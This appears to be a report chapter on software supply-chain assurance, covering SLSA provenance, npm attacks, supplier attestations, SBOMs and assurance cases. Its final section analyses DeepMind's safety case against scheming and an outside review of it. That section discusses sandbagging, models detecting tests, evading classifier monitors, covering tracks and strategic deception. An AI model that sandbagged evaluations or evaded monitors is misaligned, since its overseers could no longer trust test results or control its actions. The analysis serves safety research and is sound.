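The specification's cache rule requires a build to produce the same output whether or not it uses the cache. A service can achieve this by giving each build a separate cache or by checking stored files against known hashes before use. Separate caches would slow some builds, because each would have to download more.

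GitHub's route to L3 is for projects to call a shared workflow that somebody else maintains, rather than write their own. By August 2023, SLSA's blog had already announced L3 builders of this kind for JavaScript packages and containers. In their reply, the maintainers acknowledge that this moves trust to whoever controls the shared workflow. That is an improvement if a few experts maintain a workflow that thousands of projects use, but it also makes the workflow a more valuable target.

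L3's isolation requirements don't cover a malicious administrator at the build service. They also permit a build to download whatever its developers specify, so a pipeline that installs the latest version of a compromised scanner could meet L3. The specification leaves the idea of requiring builds to run without network access for a future version, because it would demand substantial changes to both build services and individual builds.

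#### Checking for the expected builder

SLSA recommends that users compare the builder, repository and build settings in the provenance with the values they expect. Users who don't know what to expect can accept the first version of a package and look for differences in later ones. The malicious TanStack packages would have passed this check, because their provenance correctly listed GitHub's build machine and TanStack's repository, release workflow and main branch.

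The same kind of check could have exposed the Red Hat attack on 1 June. *Trusted Publishing, Untrusted Branch* (Proulx, 2026) explains that the attackers used a maintainer's compromised account to put a counterfeit release workflow on temporary branches. npm accepted the packages because it checked the workflow's file name but not the branch. The provenance recorded the temporary branch accurately, but nobody checked it. A rule requiring releases to come from the main branch would have rejected the packages.

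A report of "provenance verified" is therefore too vague for an assurance case. An assessor needs to know which values the verification software compared and what would have made it reject the package. Software that only checked for any valid signature would have accepted both the TanStack and the Red Hat packages.

Source attestations would probably have added little at TanStack, because they show how code got into a protected branch, and the attackers' code reached the release workflow through the cache.

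#### Watching for failed runs

Both workflow runs that published malicious TanStack packages failed. Standard tools for verifying SLSA provenance do not check whether the run succeeded, so users' software would not have detected that the packages came from failed runs. SLSA's maintainers suggest an alert whenever a package is published during a run that later fails.

The alert would require few resources and should seldom go off by mistake, although a genuine release could trigger it if a step failed after the package became public. The maintainers' estimate that it could have shortened users' exposure by hours looks optimistic, because the outside researcher spotted the attack in about 20 minutes and most of the delay came afterwards, when TanStack could not remove the files. The alert would have saved hours only if npm had responded by blocking the downloads.

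The next attackers could also avoid it by not breaking the tests. TanStack's review counts the broken tests as luck.

#### Summary attestations

Few organisations can check every attestation for every dependency themselves. AI coding agents add to the work because they choose and install packages on their own. They install about 70 packages a month on a typical company computer and can install nearly 350 on a developer's machine, according to Bloom Security figures cited in *How AI coding tools could amplify software supply-chain attacks* (Adebayo, 2026). Bloom sells protection against this risk, but even a much lower number would be too many for a person to check.

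SLSA provides the verification summary attestation so that users don't have to repeat every check on a package. A trusted verifier checks the package's provenance, scan results, reviews and other attestations against a policy, then signs one statement of the result, which users check instead.

The summary is only as reliable as the policy behind it. A verifier that checked only the builder and repository would have approved the malicious TanStack packages, and users would have received another valid signature on them. Summaries also omit details, so a user who saw only "passed" for a Red Hat package would not have seen the temporary branch. If thousands of companies rely on one verifier, its mistakes will affect all of them at once. An assurance case that relies on such a summary should therefore include the policy and name the verifier.

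The format also has a small gap. The Source Track has four levels, but the specification's list of permitted values for source summaries stops at Level 3, so a project with two-person review would have to record the review separately.

#### Independent rebuilders

An independent rebuilder works from the published source on its own machines, so a poisoned cache at TanStack would not have affected it. Users could install the rebuilder's version instead of the original or, if the build is reproducible, compare the two files. SLSA's maintainers recommend rebuilding as a complement to provenance. Rebuilding is the only control in their reply that tests the finished file rather than its provenance record.

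Independent rebuilding takes time, so people who install a package within minutes of its release have to wait for the result or accept the original unchecked. A rebuilder that downloads a malicious dependency from npm will include it, just as the original builder would. Somebody also has to pay for the machines and investigate harmless differences between builds. The expense and effort seem justified for the few components that could endanger people if they were malicious, but probably not for every package on a developer's laptop.

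#### Publishing from a maintainer's own computer

The OpenJS Foundation's *Publishing securely on npm* rates publishing from a maintainer's own computer, with strong two-factor login, as the most secure option for many projects, because a build pipeline has more opaque parts. The TanStack attack supports that argument, since all three weaknesses were in the project's pipeline.

However, a project that does this gives up L2, which requires a hosted build service, and its users have to trust the maintainer and the maintainer's computer. The foundation recommends the method especially for security-critical libraries with a few trusted maintainers. XZ Utils closely matched that description, and its users had no record showing that Tan's archive differed from the repository.

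### A flaw in trusted publishing itself

Trusted publishing had another weakness that attackers could exploit without touching the victim's pipeline. Bloom Security reported it to GitHub on 6 June 2026, according to The Hacker News' *GitHub Tightens npm Publishing After Flaw Left 1,500+ Packages Vulnerable to Hijacking* (2026). GitHub gives each repository a permanent number and an address made up of the owner's and repository's names. npm checked only the address until a project had published its first release through trusted publishing.

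A maintainer might set up trusted publishing, never use it, and later rename or delete the repository. An attacker could then register the abandoned address and publish new versions of the package without stealing anything. Bloom found more than 1,500 vulnerable packages, with over 10 million downloads in total. The provenance for such a version would presumably have shown the address users expected, so their software could have detected the change of owner only by comparing the permanent number.

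GitHub's fix, introduced on 2 October, makes unused trusted publishing settings expire after 48 hours and ties a package to the repository's permanent identity when the package is first successfully released.

npm has tightened other rules as well. It rejects identity tokens from two kinds of workflow that outsiders can trigger, including the kind that TanStack used for outside proposals. This would not by itself have stopped the May attack, because the stolen token came from the ordinary release workflow. Since 8 July npm has also required users' permission before a newly installed package can run its own scripts, as Rojas (2026), in *A 16-year-old default flipped off on July 8*, reports.

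Staged publishing, which holds a new version back until a maintainer approves it, might have helped TanStack more. According to GitHub's *Multiple trusted publishing configurations for npm* (2026), maintainers can now approve a version only after a malware scan has finished. If the release workflow's token had only allowed staging, the attackers would also have needed a maintainer's approval. But at LiteLLM in October, the attacker got that approval with a second stolen token.

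## Supplier declarations and evidence that others can check

TanStack's users could check a provenance record themselves, but buyers of commercial software often get only a signed promise that the supplier develops it securely. An assurance case that relies on such a declaration depends on the signer's honesty and knowledge. Suppliers can instead provide evidence that the buyer, or somebody the buyer chooses, can test again, such as source code to rebuild. From 2022 to early 2026 the American government relied mainly on declarations, while the EU has chosen a mixture of declarations and evidence that can be tested again.

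### The American self-attestation form

President Biden issued Executive Order 14028, *Improving the Nation's Cybersecurity* (2021), five months after SolarWinds learned of the attack on its software. According to a later NIST progress report, the software supply chain often lacked transparency and adequate controls against tampering. The order called for suppliers to provide an SBOM for each product, to attest that they followed secure development practices, and to attest, as far as practicable, to the integrity and provenance of open-source components.

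NIST's Secure Software Development Framework sets out practices in four groups: preparing the organisation, protecting the software from tampering, producing well-secured software and responding to vulnerabilities. It describes the results to achieve and lets suppliers choose their methods. This suits companies of different sizes, but a reviewer who reads only that a supplier "conforms" can't tell what the supplier did.

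In September 2022 the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), part of the White House, told agencies to collect self-attestations. CISA, the government's cybersecurity agency, wrote a common form, which agencies had to obtain before using certain software, according to Inside Government Contracts' *OMB Rescinds the Common Form Secure Software Attestation Requirement* (2026). The signer declared that the company:

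- developed and built the software in secure environments
- made a good-faith effort to keep its source code supply chain trustworthy
- kept provenance for its own code and for other people's components, as far as feasible
- checked for vulnerabilities with automated tools or a comparable process

Agencies could ask for supporting records, but the form didn't require any. A deliberately false statement could be a crime, though phrases such as "good-faith effort" would make deliberate falsehood hard to prove. The statements also describe a company's practices rather than a particular release, so a supplier could follow every practice and still ship a compromised update.

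Some suppliers apparently did not keep their commitments. Another Biden order, in January 2025, said that some had committed to security practices but left well-known vulnerabilities unfixed, in a passage quoted in Anchore's *2025 Cybersecurity Executive Order*. The passage names no suppliers, although Anchore, which sells supply-chain security software, writes that the order "named and shamed" them. It also gives no numbers, so it is weak evidence of how often declarations were false. The order would have made contractors automate their attestations, according to Bloomberg Law's *Biden Cyber Order Adds Teeth to Supply-Chain Software Standards* (2025), but President Trump removed that requirement in June 2025.

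The government dropped the compulsory form on 23 January 2026. OMB's *Adopting a Risk-based Approach to Software and Hardware Security* (2026) calls the old rules "unproven and burdensome" and says they put compliance ahead of real investment in security and ignored insecure hardware. Each agency must still keep a complete inventory of its software and hardware, and must write assurance policies that match its own risks. It may still use the form or NIST's framework, and may write contracts that let it request a current SBOM.

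The memo gives no figures on how the form performed and doesn't replace it with stronger evidence. One agency could now insist on rebuilding a supplier's releases while another accepts less than the old form required.

### The EU's Cyber Resilience Act

The Cyber Resilience Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/2847, covers most products sold in the EU that have software or a data connection. It exempts medical devices and cars, which have their own rules, so it would not apply to the infusion pump.

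Manufacturers must assess a product's security risks, handle vulnerabilities throughout a stated support period, and exercise due diligence when they use third-party components, including open-source ones. They must include an SBOM in the product's technical documentation and then sign a declaration that the product conforms. They can assess conformity themselves for most products, but some riskier kinds need an outside assessor.

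Under the text adopted in 2024, the Act applies in stages:

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 11 June 2026 | Rules for the bodies that assess conformity |
| 11 September 2026 | Manufacturers must report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe incidents, with a first warning within 24 hours |
| 11 December 2027 | Everything else, including the SBOM and the declaration |

The Act differs from the American form in how a supplier's signed declaration is checked and enforced. Authorities can demand the technical documentation and compare it with the product, and fines for breaking the main requirements can reach €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. However, the public has no right to see the SBOM, so a customer who wants one has to ask for it in the contract.

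Due diligence on open-source components is harder to document, because a volunteer who gives code away has no contract with the manufacturer and no duty to sign anything. OpenSSF (2026), an industry foundation for open-source security, is promoting Gemara, a project that aims to simplify attestations and help companies meet their due diligence duty.

### What an SBOM can and cannot show

CISA's *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026), written with agencies from 13 other countries, describes an SBOM as a nested list of ingredients. The list gives details of each component, including its name, version, producer and relationship to other components. The new edition adds ten fields, including a hash of each component, the tool that made the list and the author's digital signature.

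A software bill of materials (SBOM) is most useful when somebody discovers a problem. On the day Freund exposed the back door in XZ Utils, a hospital with good SBOMs could have searched them for version 5.6.0 and found the affected products within minutes. Without them, it would have had to ask every supplier or inspect every machine.

The day before, the same SBOMs would have accurately listed XZ Utils 5.6.0, perhaps with the correct hash, but given no warning. An SBOM identifies components but contains no evidence that their authors are honest or that the code is harmless.

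An SBOM can also leave out components. The Cyber Resilience Act requires only the top level of dependencies, so an SBOM could list a login server but not XZ, which the server loaded indirectly. Under CISA's guidance, each component should have its own SBOM, so XZ would have been listed if everyone had complied.

TechInformed's *SBOM guidance adds detail but no test for missing components* points out that the baseline in the 2026 guidance does not require anyone to confirm the accuracy, coverage or completeness of a software bill of materials (SBOM). The author's signature shows who vouches for the SBOM, but that person may have trusted a faulty tool.

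Suppose, for illustration, that the tool that generates a software bill of materials (SBOM) misses 2% of components. If a product contains XZ, the chance that its SBOM omits XZ is 0.02. If the product doesn't contain XZ, the SBOM will almost certainly not list it. An SBOM without XZ is therefore about 50 times more probable if the product is free of it, which is good evidence. But this calculation assumes that omissions are honest mistakes. If a supplier deliberately removes an outdated component from the list, the SBOM will omit it whether or not the product contains it. The likelihood ratio is then 1, so the component's absence from the list is not evidence that the product is free of it.

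The new hashes let customers check part of an SBOM. A customer who can find a component as a separate file in the product can calculate its hash and compare it with the one listed. This doesn't work for components that the compiler has merged into a larger program. Finding components that the SBOM omits requires a separate analysis of the product.

### An assurance case built on supplier practices

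Researchers at the Software Engineering Institute (SEI), a research centre funded by the American government, had worked supply-chain risk into an assurance case long before the order. Ellison, Goodenough and colleagues (2010), in *Evaluating and Mitigating Software Supply Chain Security Risks*, start from the claim that supply-chain security risks for a product are as low as is reasonably practicable. They support it with four smaller claims:

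- The supplier follows practices that reduce the risk.
- The delivered product is acceptably secure.
- The method of delivery guards against malicious code in transit.
- The customer uses the product securely.

The first claim is developed in the most detail. The evidence for it includes training records, instructors' credentials, lists of approved compilers and the share of code that analysis tools cover. If the supplier has its own suppliers, a reviewer repeats the whole case for each of them. The claim about delivery and a claim that an independent evaluation found the product secure both end in a diagram symbol that marks them as still to be developed.

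Much of this evidence resembles the self-attestation form with documents attached. It supports the claim that the supplier's engineers are competent and careful, and therefore less likely to introduce weaknesses by accident. It would not reveal that someone had replaced a source file on the build server.

Reviewers colour each piece of evidence green, yellow or red, then use their judgement to colour the claims it supports. Ellison and colleagues say that a claim with mixed support should seldom be green. The method is crude, but it makes a gap in one place harder to overlook when the evidence elsewhere is strong.

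Reviewers tried the model on a defence programme still in development, and the trial showed how hard such evidence is to get. The programme had no money to pay the contractors for a meeting, and most documents could not be released to outsiders, so the reviewers relied on one software development plan and a group interview with government staff. When they asked whether the supplier could write secure code, the answer was about how it handled classified information. The contractors also competed for other work, so each reported problems to the government but not to the others.

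To get much of the missing evidence, the programme office would have had to change the contract and presumably pay more. It could not demand coding or training records because nobody had asked for them before signing.

### Linking the evidence to one file

Three researchers at Raytheon BBN Technologies proposed a narrower case in response to the 2021 order. Pal, Paulos and Schantz, in *Assuring SW Supply Chains Against Indirect Attacks*, look only at the stretch between source code and signed release. Each release, which they call B, should come with linked evidence for three claims:

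- B passed all the required tests and scans.
- The build made B from approved imports and committed source code C, and from nothing else.
- C includes only code that serves a stated requirement or change request.

The repeated letters matter because each record must concern the same file as the next. All three claims must hold, so excellent test results cannot make up for an unapproved import.

Pal and colleagues admit that the second claim is the difficult one, and give SolarWinds as their example. They call for research into builds that generate, as a by-product, proof of which files the compiler read. Independent rebuilding now provides this proof for some software, and provenance that meets the higher SLSA levels provides part of it.

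The third claim would take a lot of work to support, because somebody has to match every change with a reason. A plausible reason also doesn't show that a change is safe, since Jia Tan gave plausible reasons for malicious ones. They also suggest using MD5, an old hash function, to show that a source file is valid. This is no longer safe, because an attacker can prepare a harmless file and a harmful one with the same MD5 hash. A modern function such as SHA-256 avoids this problem.

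One proposal is to set stricter requirements for more critical software. An agency could still accept a signature alone for an unimportant program, but would want evidence of how a program was built if people's lives depend on it. This would direct spending to where it does the most good, provided that the agency knows which programs are critical. That can be hard to judge, as with XZ, which looked like a minor compression tool.

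### The Trustable Software Framework

The Eclipse Foundation, which hosts open-source projects, publishes the most detailed of these schemes, the Trustable Software Framework. A project using it tries to support a fixed set of claims, called assertions, and gives each a score from 0 to 1. Three of them bear directly on the supply chain:

| Assertion | Evidence requested | A question from its checklist |
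|---|---|---|
| Supply chain: the project keeps its own copies of all source code, including that of its tools | A list of components and where each came from; a successful build without outside sources or cached files; update logs; copies that reject attempts to rewrite their history | Does the list include every build tool? |
| Inputs: the project has assessed everything that can influence the result | Lists of components and tools; who assessed each one, when and in which version; what could go wrong, how serious it would be and whether anyone would notice | Does the assessment cover the current version? |
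| Tests: others can reproduce the tests and the environments they run in | The configuration of the test tools and environments; proof that rebuilding the test tools gives the same files | Can the team repeat every test scenario? |

Under the framework, every input is untrusted until someone has assessed it, whatever standards it is said to meet. The assessor must consider whether a tool could add unwanted changes, miss faults or produce misleading data. Bloomfield and colleagues listed much the same dangers in 2013.

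Several details of the guidance would have helped in the earlier cases. Building without cached files would have kept out the poisoned cache at TanStack. The guidance warns that repositories may hold files that can't be read as text, and the XZ back door was in two such files. The checklist also covers how the project obtained its first compiler, which is where Thompson's attack would be hidden. A private copy would not have helped against the XZ attack, because the copy would have contained the malicious files too.

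The framework also relies on declarations when a supplier provides only a compiled file. The project can't keep or rebuild the source, so it must rely on the supplier's attestations and its own experience of the supplier. The guidance calls for the fraction of the software this applies to, so that a reader can at least see how much depends on trust. Eclipse S-CORE's *Assertions*, a version of the framework for car software, also calls for a qualification review of any tool whose faults could be serious or hard to notice.

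#### How the scores combine

A small open-source program for monitoring and controlling connected cars has published its scores. The assertions belong to larger groups, and each group's score is the plain average of its members:

| Group | Scores of its assertions | Group score |
|---|---|---:|
| Provenance | Supply chain 0.0, inputs 0.6 | 0.30 |
| Construction | Tests 0.8, releases 0.7, contents of each release 0.7 | 0.73 |

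The project scores zero for supply chain because it offers no evidence that it keeps its own copies of source code. Its score of 0.6 for inputs is based on a statement that all dependencies come from one official package site, at fixed versions, and that a scanner checks them for known flaws. This statement is useful, but it leaves out the tools, which the assertion also covers.

Averaging the scores hides the zero. Provenance would fail under Pal and colleagues' rule that every claim must hold. With averaging, it gets 0.30, and a perfect score for inputs would have raised it to 0.50 even though the project still had no copies. Graydon and Holloway found the same kind of masking in other techniques. The framework's guidance says the statements should be ordered or weighted to show their importance, but the averages treat them all equally.

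The 0.8 for tests is more misleading. The project supports it by stating that every operation has a test and that the tests run automatically. That is a reason to think the program works, but it has little bearing on the assertion that others can reproduce the test environment from copies the project controls, and the project scored zero for such copies. In the terms used for the brake trials, the evidence may be trustworthy but is not relevant. The project marks the link between the statement and the assertion as not yet reviewed. If a reviewer reduced the 0.8 to zero, the construction score would drop from 0.73 to 0.47.

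This is a hobby-sized program, not a safety case for a train. The published material was also enough for an outsider to find the problem, which would not have been possible with only a signed declaration of "0.73".

The framework suggests a formula for scoring releases that has a fault of its own:

score = R / (R + N + B + M / (M + X))

R is the number of components that rebuild identically, N the number that don't, and B the number that come only as compiled files. M is the number of components of which the project has its own copy, and X the number of which it has none. If a project with R = 90, N = 5 and B = 5 has copies of everything, the last term is 1 and the score is 90/101, or 0.891. If it has copies of nothing, the term is 0 and the score rises to 0.900. Keeping copies therefore slightly lowers the score, although the formula is supposed to reward it. Multiplying R / (R + N + B)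 by M / (M + X) would make more sense, giving 0.90 with copies of everything and 0.45 with copies of half. The guidance says only that the score "could possibly" be calculated with its formula, so the formula looks like an unfinished idea.

The checklists may be more valuable than the numbers. One checklist includes the question of whether a bonus might encourage people to manipulate the list of bugs. SPI's managers received bonuses tied partly to production while they were altering strength tests.

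### What companies do with their security evidence

Most of these schemes assume that a company can find its evidence. In *Managing Security Evidence in Safety-Critical Organizations*, Mohamad, Steghöfer and colleagues (2024) interviewed 12 people at six European companies that work on cars, trucks and medical technology. They concluded that the management of security evidence was too immature for what regulators were starting to require. People at three of the companies said they had no specific structure for storing security evidence. In the larger companies, practice varied from team to team.

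The sample is small and probably makes the industry look better than it is. The researchers chose companies from their own contacts, and many of those they approached said they had nobody working on the subject yet.

Two of the companies kept evidence in a central tool, and four left it with individual projects or teams. A central store makes evidence easier to find and check, but its administrators have wide powers over the data, which creates a risk of tampering. Scattered records are harder for one person to alter all at once, but their quality is also harder to control, and a vehicle function may need evidence from many separate systems. Some interviewees favoured an index that links to the evidence where it is already stored. Adding a hash to each link would be easy and would let reviewers check whether a file had changed since it was filed.

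An interviewee at a maker of heavy vehicles warned against keeping all of a product's security evidence in one place, because it is "an attractive material for attackers". A penetration test report, for example, may describe weaknesses the testers could not fix. Another interviewee expected companies to become less willing to share such data, which would add bureaucracy and delay.

Besides collecting promises from suppliers, the heavy-vehicle maker audits them, asks for their audit reports and certificates, and analyses risks with their developers, since it is responsible to its own customers and "can never blame the supplier". Its vehicles last 15 to 20 years, so it may need evidence from a supplier long after the original team has left.

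Lawsuits are another reason to keep accurate records, because the company's legal team would gather evidence about a faulty part for the court, where the opposing side could use it too. But this may also discourage engineers from writing down their doubts, which an assurance case needs.

### When a promise is enough

Declarations are cheap enough for an agency that buys thousands of products, since it doesn't need a laboratory to check them, and they let suppliers keep their secrets. A court can also hold a supplier to a signed declaration. SPI's false certificates led to a guilty plea and payments of $46.9 million, and that risk may persuade a company to fix its build server before an executive signs.

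But the deterrent works only if somebody eventually discovers the lie, which took 19 years at SPI. It doesn't deter a signer who sincerely believes a false declaration, such as an executive who doesn't know that attackers have taken over the company's build server. It also wouldn't have deterred the person using the name Jia Tan, who couldn't be sued without being identified.

A compulsory declaration is also weak evidence because every supplier that wants the contract has to sign. Suppose, for illustration, that 99% of careful suppliers sign and 90% of careless ones do too. The likelihood ratio is then 1.1. If fear of prosecution stops half of those careless signers, it rises to 2.2. The form might still have been worthwhile, because some careless suppliers may have improved their practices in order to sign honestly, but that benefit comes from the rule rather than the signed document.

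Evidence that customers can check is harder to fake because they don't have to trust the supplier. If a supplier falsely claims that a release matches its source code, an honest person who rebuilds it from that code will find the mismatch. The main objections are the extra work and the loss of secrecy. Engineers have to make builds reproducible, keep copies of hundreds of components and investigate differences that turn out to be harmless. A supplier may refuse to show its source code to a customer who also buys from its rivals.

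An independent laboratory can avoid much of the secrecy problem by rebuilding the release under a confidentiality agreement. The customer still relies on a declaration, but it comes from a laboratory with less to gain from the sale than the supplier. AI developers have begun to let outsiders review confidential safety evidence in a similar way. Pal and colleagues' graded demands would spare most software the cost.

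Evidence that can be checked protects nobody if no one checks it. Many TanStack users never verified a signature, and an agency that files an SBOM without reading it gains little more than it would from filing a supplier's promise. A buyer with a small budget might do better to recheck a few randomly chosen releases than to collect evidence about all of them.

Some facts will always need a declaration, because testing a file can't show that the supplier has reported every breach it knows about or that nobody has bribed its staff. For other facts, a buyer can ask for both a signed statement that the evidence is accurate and the right to test it. The SEI's trial suggests that buyers should get that right written into the contract before anyone signs, while the supplier still wants the sale.

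## Google DeepMind's safety case and its outside review

The right to test a product provides little assurance if the product can detect the test. Volkswagen's diesel cars passed American regulators' tests for years because their engine software contained what regulators call a defeat device. It tracked the steering wheel's position, speed, air pressure and engine running time. When the readings matched the official laboratory test, in which a car drives on rollers and nobody steers, the software ran the emission controls at full strength, but it weakened them on the road.

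In 2013 researchers from West Virginia University measured the emissions of diesel cars on ordinary roads. A Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the US limit for nitrogen oxides, and a Passat 5 to 20 times. Both cars stayed within the limit on laboratory rollers. Volkswagen blamed technical problems and unusual driving conditions, and began recalling cars for a software update in December 2014. Tests by California's regulator found that the update had done little. In September 2015, when regulators would not approve its next diesel models, Volkswagen admitted using a defeat device. The US Environmental Protection Agency issued a notice of violation that month, saying the cars emitted up to 40 times the limit on the road.

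Unlike SPI's certificates, the laboratory records were accurate. The instruments worked and the testers had the right cars. But more laboratory tests would have produced more misleading passes, because the cars behaved differently on the road.

AI developers face a problem similar to defeat devices, although nobody has to program the cheating. A model that learns to tell tests from ordinary use might hide a dangerous ability by deliberately underperforming on tests, which researchers call sandbagging. Sandbagging is a central difficulty for the safety case that Google DeepMind published in May 2025.

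### The argument that Gemini cannot scheme

Phuong and colleagues at DeepMind set out the case in *Evaluating Frontier Models for Stealth and Situational Awareness*. It concerns scheming, in which an AI model covertly pursues goals that its developers did not intend. Showing that a model has no such goals is very hard. They argue instead that Gemini 2.5 Pro, used inside the company, could not cause severe harm even if it had them:

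- A scheming model needs two abilities to cause severe harm. One is basic situational awareness, the ability to work out and use relevant facts about its own setting. The other is stealth equal to that of the most skilled humans.
- Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of the two.

The first premise relies partly on an analogy with employees. Ordinary oversight has stopped all but the most skilled people from sabotaging the company, so a model under similar oversight would have to be equally skilled to sabotage it. The second premise relies on five tests of stealth and eleven of awareness.

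Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes some of the tests. In "Max Tokens", the model's settings allow only short answers but its task needs a long one, so it has to detect the limit and change the settings. In "Strategic Rule Breaking", the model handles customer support requests and can resolve more of them by breaking the rules, but a separate system occasionally checks for violations and penalises them.

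Gemini 3 Pro solved three of eleven awareness challenges and one of four stealth challenges. The report lists five stealth challenges in one passage and four in another. The company concluded that the model lacked the abilities needed to reach Google's warning level for misalignment.

Google ran these tests on "a similar earlier version" of Gemini 3 Pro because Google's general tests had shown no material change in the final version. That is a reason to expect similar results from the released model, but it is not a test of that model. Google reports results from 50 attempts, far fewer than a model in daily use across a company would get. Even a model that failed all 50 could have a true success rate of up to about 6%, at 95% confidence.

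Outside testers found that Gemini 3 Pro had a "substantial propensity for strategic deception in certain limited circumstances". Google replied that severe harm was still very unlikely because the model was not capable enough of stealth and situational awareness. This reply relies heavily on tests of those abilities, but a model's failures on such tests deserve less trust if the model is inclined to deceive.

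### How the reviewers worked

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett et al., 2026) describes a review of the case using Assurance 2.0, a method that team member Robin Bloomfield helped to invent. Six reviewers each spent about a day a week on it for three months. They first read the case and wrote down their doubts separately, so that they wouldn't influence one another. They then checked the logic, listed ways the model could cause severe harm, weighed the test results and built three countercases. They said they were trying to show that the system was unsafe, to counter its developer's bias.

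The reviewers spent much of their effort finding out what the case covered. Its main claim, that the model "could not cause severe harm even if it was misaligned", left out the restriction to scheming. The case did not define severe harm, so the reviewers chose their own threshold: losses above $1 billion, more than 100 deaths, or thousands of casualties from one incident. "Internal deployment" could have meant deployment within DeepMind alone or across all of Google, which has about 185,000 employees and products used by billions of people.

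It was also unclear whether "the model" included the software around it. The reviewers sketched a deployed system with eleven components, such as memory, tools, monitors and human reviewers. DeepMind mainly tested the language model, but the other components can provide what it lacks. For example, if an employee pastes a description of the company's network into a prompt, the model needs less situational awareness to misuse that network.

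For this reason, the reviewers wanted DeepMind to show that the model lacked both abilities, not just one. DeepMind's version is logically valid if severe harm requires both, but the reviewers' stricter version would give some protection if that premise were wrong.

### Oversight and the company behind the model

One countercase challenges the claim that people under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. In 2012, faulty trading software at Knight Capital sent more than four million orders in 45 minutes and cost the firm over $460 million. In each incident, one bad change got past the normal controls without exceptional stealth.

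Knight's loss is a poor example because it is less than half of the reviewers' own threshold for severe harm. CrowdStrike's loss is enough on its own, because a single exception disproves a claim that something cannot happen. Both losses were accidental, however, and a saboteur who had to avoid suspicion over many months might need more skill.

Barrett and colleagues also doubt that oversight of AI will match oversight of people. Models produce more work than anyone can read, copies of one model share the same flaws, and reviewers get tired or come to trust the output. In DeepMind's test of decision sabotage, models swayed people's decisions undetected 35–56% of the time.

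According to another countercase, no amount of product testing can justify deployment. The developer would also need to show that it controls changes between versions, protects its testing software, gives somebody the authority to resist commercial pressure, and employs competent safety staff. Evidence of this kind is already expected in aviation and nuclear power. It would give a reader some reason to believe that the tested and deployed models were the same, though it would not reveal a hidden ability in Gemini.

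### How many tests there really were

The remaining countercase concerns the awareness tests. Nine of the eleven follow one pattern, in which the model must realise that it cannot finish a task without changing a configuration file, so Barrett and colleagues count only about three distinct tests. A model that understood its situation could also fail all eleven because it used tools poorly or lacked persistence.

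The loss of evidence can be large. Suppose an unaware model fails every test, while an aware model that tries its best fails each test half the time. Eleven independent failures would be 2,048 times more probable from the unaware model, but three would be only eight times more probable.

The stealth tests differ more from one another, but the reviewers found only two of the five informative:

| Stealth test | What it mainly examines | Reviewers' judgement |
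|---|---|---|
| Cover your tracks | Completing a hidden action and its cover-up | Meaningful support for DeepMind |
| Classifier evasion | Getting forbidden content past an active monitor | Meaningful support for DeepMind |
| Strategic rule breaking | Long-term planning under occasional checks | Limited, since weak planning could also explain failure |
| Oversight pattern | Acting around a pattern of oversight | Weak evidence against DeepMind |
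| Decision sabotage | Influencing a person's decision | Weak evidence against DeepMind; measures persuasion more than stealth |

Several tests also overlap in the skills they need, so their results are less independent than five separate names suggest.

The reviewers considered likelihood ratios but published only verbal ratings, because numbers would have been too subjective. They found moderate support for the claim that Gemini 2.5 Pro performs poorly on DeepMind's tasks, and weak support for the claim that it lacks the abilities that would matter in deployment. These ratings seem fair, because the model's failures are evidence for the claims and passing every test would have been more worrying.

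### Why sandbagging is hard to rule out

A model that fails an awareness test may not understand its situation, or it may understand well enough to fail deliberately and hide its awareness. The first explanation is reassuring, but the score would be the same under the second, which is alarming.

Extra tests do little to tell them apart. If the earlier example includes a 10% chance that an aware model fails everything on purpose, the likelihood ratio for eleven independent failures drops from 2,048 to just under 10, and for three failures from 8 to 4.7. More tests of this kind can never raise it above 10, because they all share one possible source of error, the model. The infusion pump's results had a similar limit when they all went through one database that somebody might have rigged.

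DeepMind acknowledged sandbagging as a limitation, but Barrett and colleagues object that DeepMind still treated the results as reliable, without applying any countermeasure or calculating how much the conclusion depended on the model trying its best. Their objection is an undercutting defeater, meaning that it challenges the evidence for safety without showing that the model is dangerous. They did not find that Gemini had sandbagged.

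Gemini models sometimes recognise tests. *Testing Gemini models for scheming tendencies* describes an automated tool that places them in simulated work settings, and reports misbehaviour in about 2–3% of scenarios, and in up to 8% when the auditing program pushed harder. A model that recognised a scenario as a test usually behaved more safely, but sometimes less safely, so the 2–3% could be too low or too high as an estimate for real use. These tests measure what a model tends to do, and good behaviour under observation does not prove that the model would also hide an ability.

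Anyone with the right equipment could measure a Volkswagen's emissions outside the official test, because every drive produced exhaust. An AI model's ability to commit severe sabotage is harder to check this way, because the model may never use it until the day it causes harm, so it isn't safe to wait for ordinary use to reveal it.

Developers can still disguise the test as ordinary work, train the model to do its best on similar tasks, or examine its internal workings for signs of knowledge that its answers don't reveal. The reviewers suggest the last two, which they call elicitation and interpretability. A large, sudden improvement after a little training would be a warning sign. No improvement would be more reassuring than a low score alone, although the training might have been inadequate.

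### DeepMind's position

DeepMind had anticipated many of the objections, including sandbagging, tests that might be too hard or too narrow, noisy comparisons with humans, and the speed of AI relative to its overseers. It also called one of its thresholds "somewhat arbitrary". Despite these doubts, it expected the conclusion to hold in the near future. The reviewers reply that a developer who accepts such doubts should estimate the remaining risk and explain why it is acceptable.

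DeepMind and the outside reviewers had little debate. DeepMind clarified the main claim before the review began and could comment on a draft, but Barrett and colleagues report no rebuttal.

DeepMind's best defence is that the safety case may have been research rather than the basis for releasing a model. In September 2025, Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* described its misalignment levels as "exploratory and intended for illustration only". The reviewers could not tell which purpose the case served and judged it as support for a deployment decision. They also note that safety engineers often require failure probabilities around one in a billion. Showing this with 95% confidence through testing alone would take about three billion trials without a failure, which no AI developer could achieve. The reviewers say that the gaps reflect the state of the field.

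That defence weakened ten days before the review's date. The version of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) published on 17 April made stealth and situational awareness a "tracked" capability level. Models that reach it get periodic risk assessments, which also cover risky internal uses. Models that reach none of the framework's levels count as acceptable for deployment, so a model that sandbagged could evade both the test and the extra scrutiny. The framework requires a safety case only at higher, "critical" levels, so reaching the stealth and situational awareness level does not by itself require one.

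Google has since given the problem more attention. Its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report*, published in October 2026, includes a section on "Evaluation awareness and deliberate underperformance" in its assessment of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks.

The review appeared after eleven months, too late to affect the original case, which DeepMind had limited to Gemini 2.5 Pro and immediate successors within four months.

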